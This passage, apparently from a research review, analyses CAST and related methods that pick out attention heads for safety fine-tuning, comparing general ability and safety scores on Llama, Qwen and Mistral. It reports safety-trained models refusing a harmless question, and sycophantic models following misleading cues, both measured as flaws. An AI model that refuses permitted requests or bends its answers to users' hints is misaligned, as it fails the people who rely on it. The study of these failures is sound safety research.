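| None (original model) | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter (CAST) | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |
| All, with PCGrad | 59.7 / 89.8 | 74.1 / 77.0 | 38.6 / 58.9 |
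| Random quarter, with PCGrad | 60.2 / 89.8 | 57.7 / 74.6 | 35.8 / 65.9 |
| CAST with PCGrad | 64.8 / 89.7 | 74.2 / 80.4 | 36.5 / 65.4 |

CAST kept much more general ability than training all heads did. On Llama it was also slightly safer, but on Qwen and Mistral its safety score was seven to eight points lower. The abstract's statement that CAST reduces the loss of general ability "without compromising safety" is therefore true only of Llama.

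Most of CAST's gain in general ability over training all heads comes from training fewer heads. Training a random quarter of the heads gave 74% to 88% of that gain. Choosing the lowest-conflict quarter instead added 3.5 points on Llama, 2.8 on Qwen and 1.7 on Mistral. Compared with the random quarter, it made Qwen safer but Llama and Mistral slightly less safe.

In one experiment on Llama, Cai and colleagues trained three quarters of the heads. The general score was 56.0 when they left out the highest-conflict quarter and 57.8 when they left out the lowest-conflict quarter. Training all heads gave 36.8, so leaving out either quarter prevented most of the additional loss. This contradicts their claim that a small group of high-conflict heads accounts for most of the lost ability.

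The steep drop from training all heads is largely in mathematics. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 87.4% to 20.8%, and Qwen's from 91.0% to 24.2%, while Qwen's MMLU score fell by less than a point. In Cai and colleagues' examples, the model skipped its working or refused a harmless question about babysitting pay. It may have lost its tendency to reason step by step more than its ability to calculate.

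The GSM8K scores also vary in ways that the conflict score does not explain. Training the highest-conflict quarter of Qwen's heads gave 36.2% when the conflict scores came from 500 MMLU questions, but 86.8% when they came from 100. Either the smaller sample selected very different heads, or small differences in training can decide whether the model keeps showing its working. Either way, a gap of a few points between CAST and random heads is weak evidence.

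The results also depend on the calibration questions. With 100 GSM8K problems in place of MMLU questions, the lowest-conflict quarter had the worst general score of the four groups on Llama, at 54.7, compared with 62.1 for the best. On Qwen, the second-highest-conflict quarter did best. Cai and colleagues suggest that removing one head at a time misses heads that matter for reasoning, because other heads can stand in for them.

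Scoring is also slow, taking about a minute per head with 100 examples, or roughly 17 hours on one processor for the Llama model's 1,024 heads. The final version of the paper reports that CAST also works on key and value matrices, with preference training, and on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

### Tests on a second safety or honesty dataset

CAST's safety evaluation included two sets of harmful prompts, WildGuard and DAN, that Cai and colleagues had not used to choose or train heads. In the runs without PCGrad, every trained model responded to these prompts more safely than the original model. But training the lowest-conflict heads did better than training random ones in only two of the six comparisons, so the safety training carried over to new prompts, but the choice of heads hardly mattered. The evaluation lacks harmless prompts that look dangerous, which would show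 whether the models had started refusing safe requests.

*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for selected heads. It tests Soteria, a method that targets heads responsible for harmful output, on the MultiJail and XThreatBench datasets in languages with different amounts of training data. Soteria reduced harmful output much more than the same intervention on random heads. The work describes the effect of intervening on random heads as marginal, but for Llama in medium-resource languages, this intervention cut the share of harmful outputs on MultiJail from 0.44 to 0.29.

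For sycophancy, the best evidence that different datasets involve the same heads comes from an experiment that didn't train heads. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) added four kinds of misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggested answer or a fake earlier answer from the model. It then replaced the outputs of selected heads with their outputs without the cue. In three models, doing this to eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the answer changes caused by the cues, compared with at most 8% for random heads. In the two models tested for transfer, heads chosen without using one kind of cue still reversed 60% to 98% of the changes that cue caused. The same heads played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers.

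These heads are not necessarily the best ones to train. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the aligned model, the aligned model followed cues about as often as before. In two other models, the final stage of reinforcement learning had made the cues more effective. Swapping attention patterns between the versions from before and after that stage, in six layers below the main cue-reading heads, moved the effect of suggested answers 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. Training can therefore change a behaviour by changing the input to the heads responsible for it.

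None of these studies chose heads using one safety or honesty dataset and then trained them on another. LoFiT comes closest, but it swapped heads only between TruthfulQA and two reasoning tasks. A direct test could choose heads using prompts that challenge factual answers, then train them on opinion questions. The controls would be random heads and heads chosen using the opinion questions.
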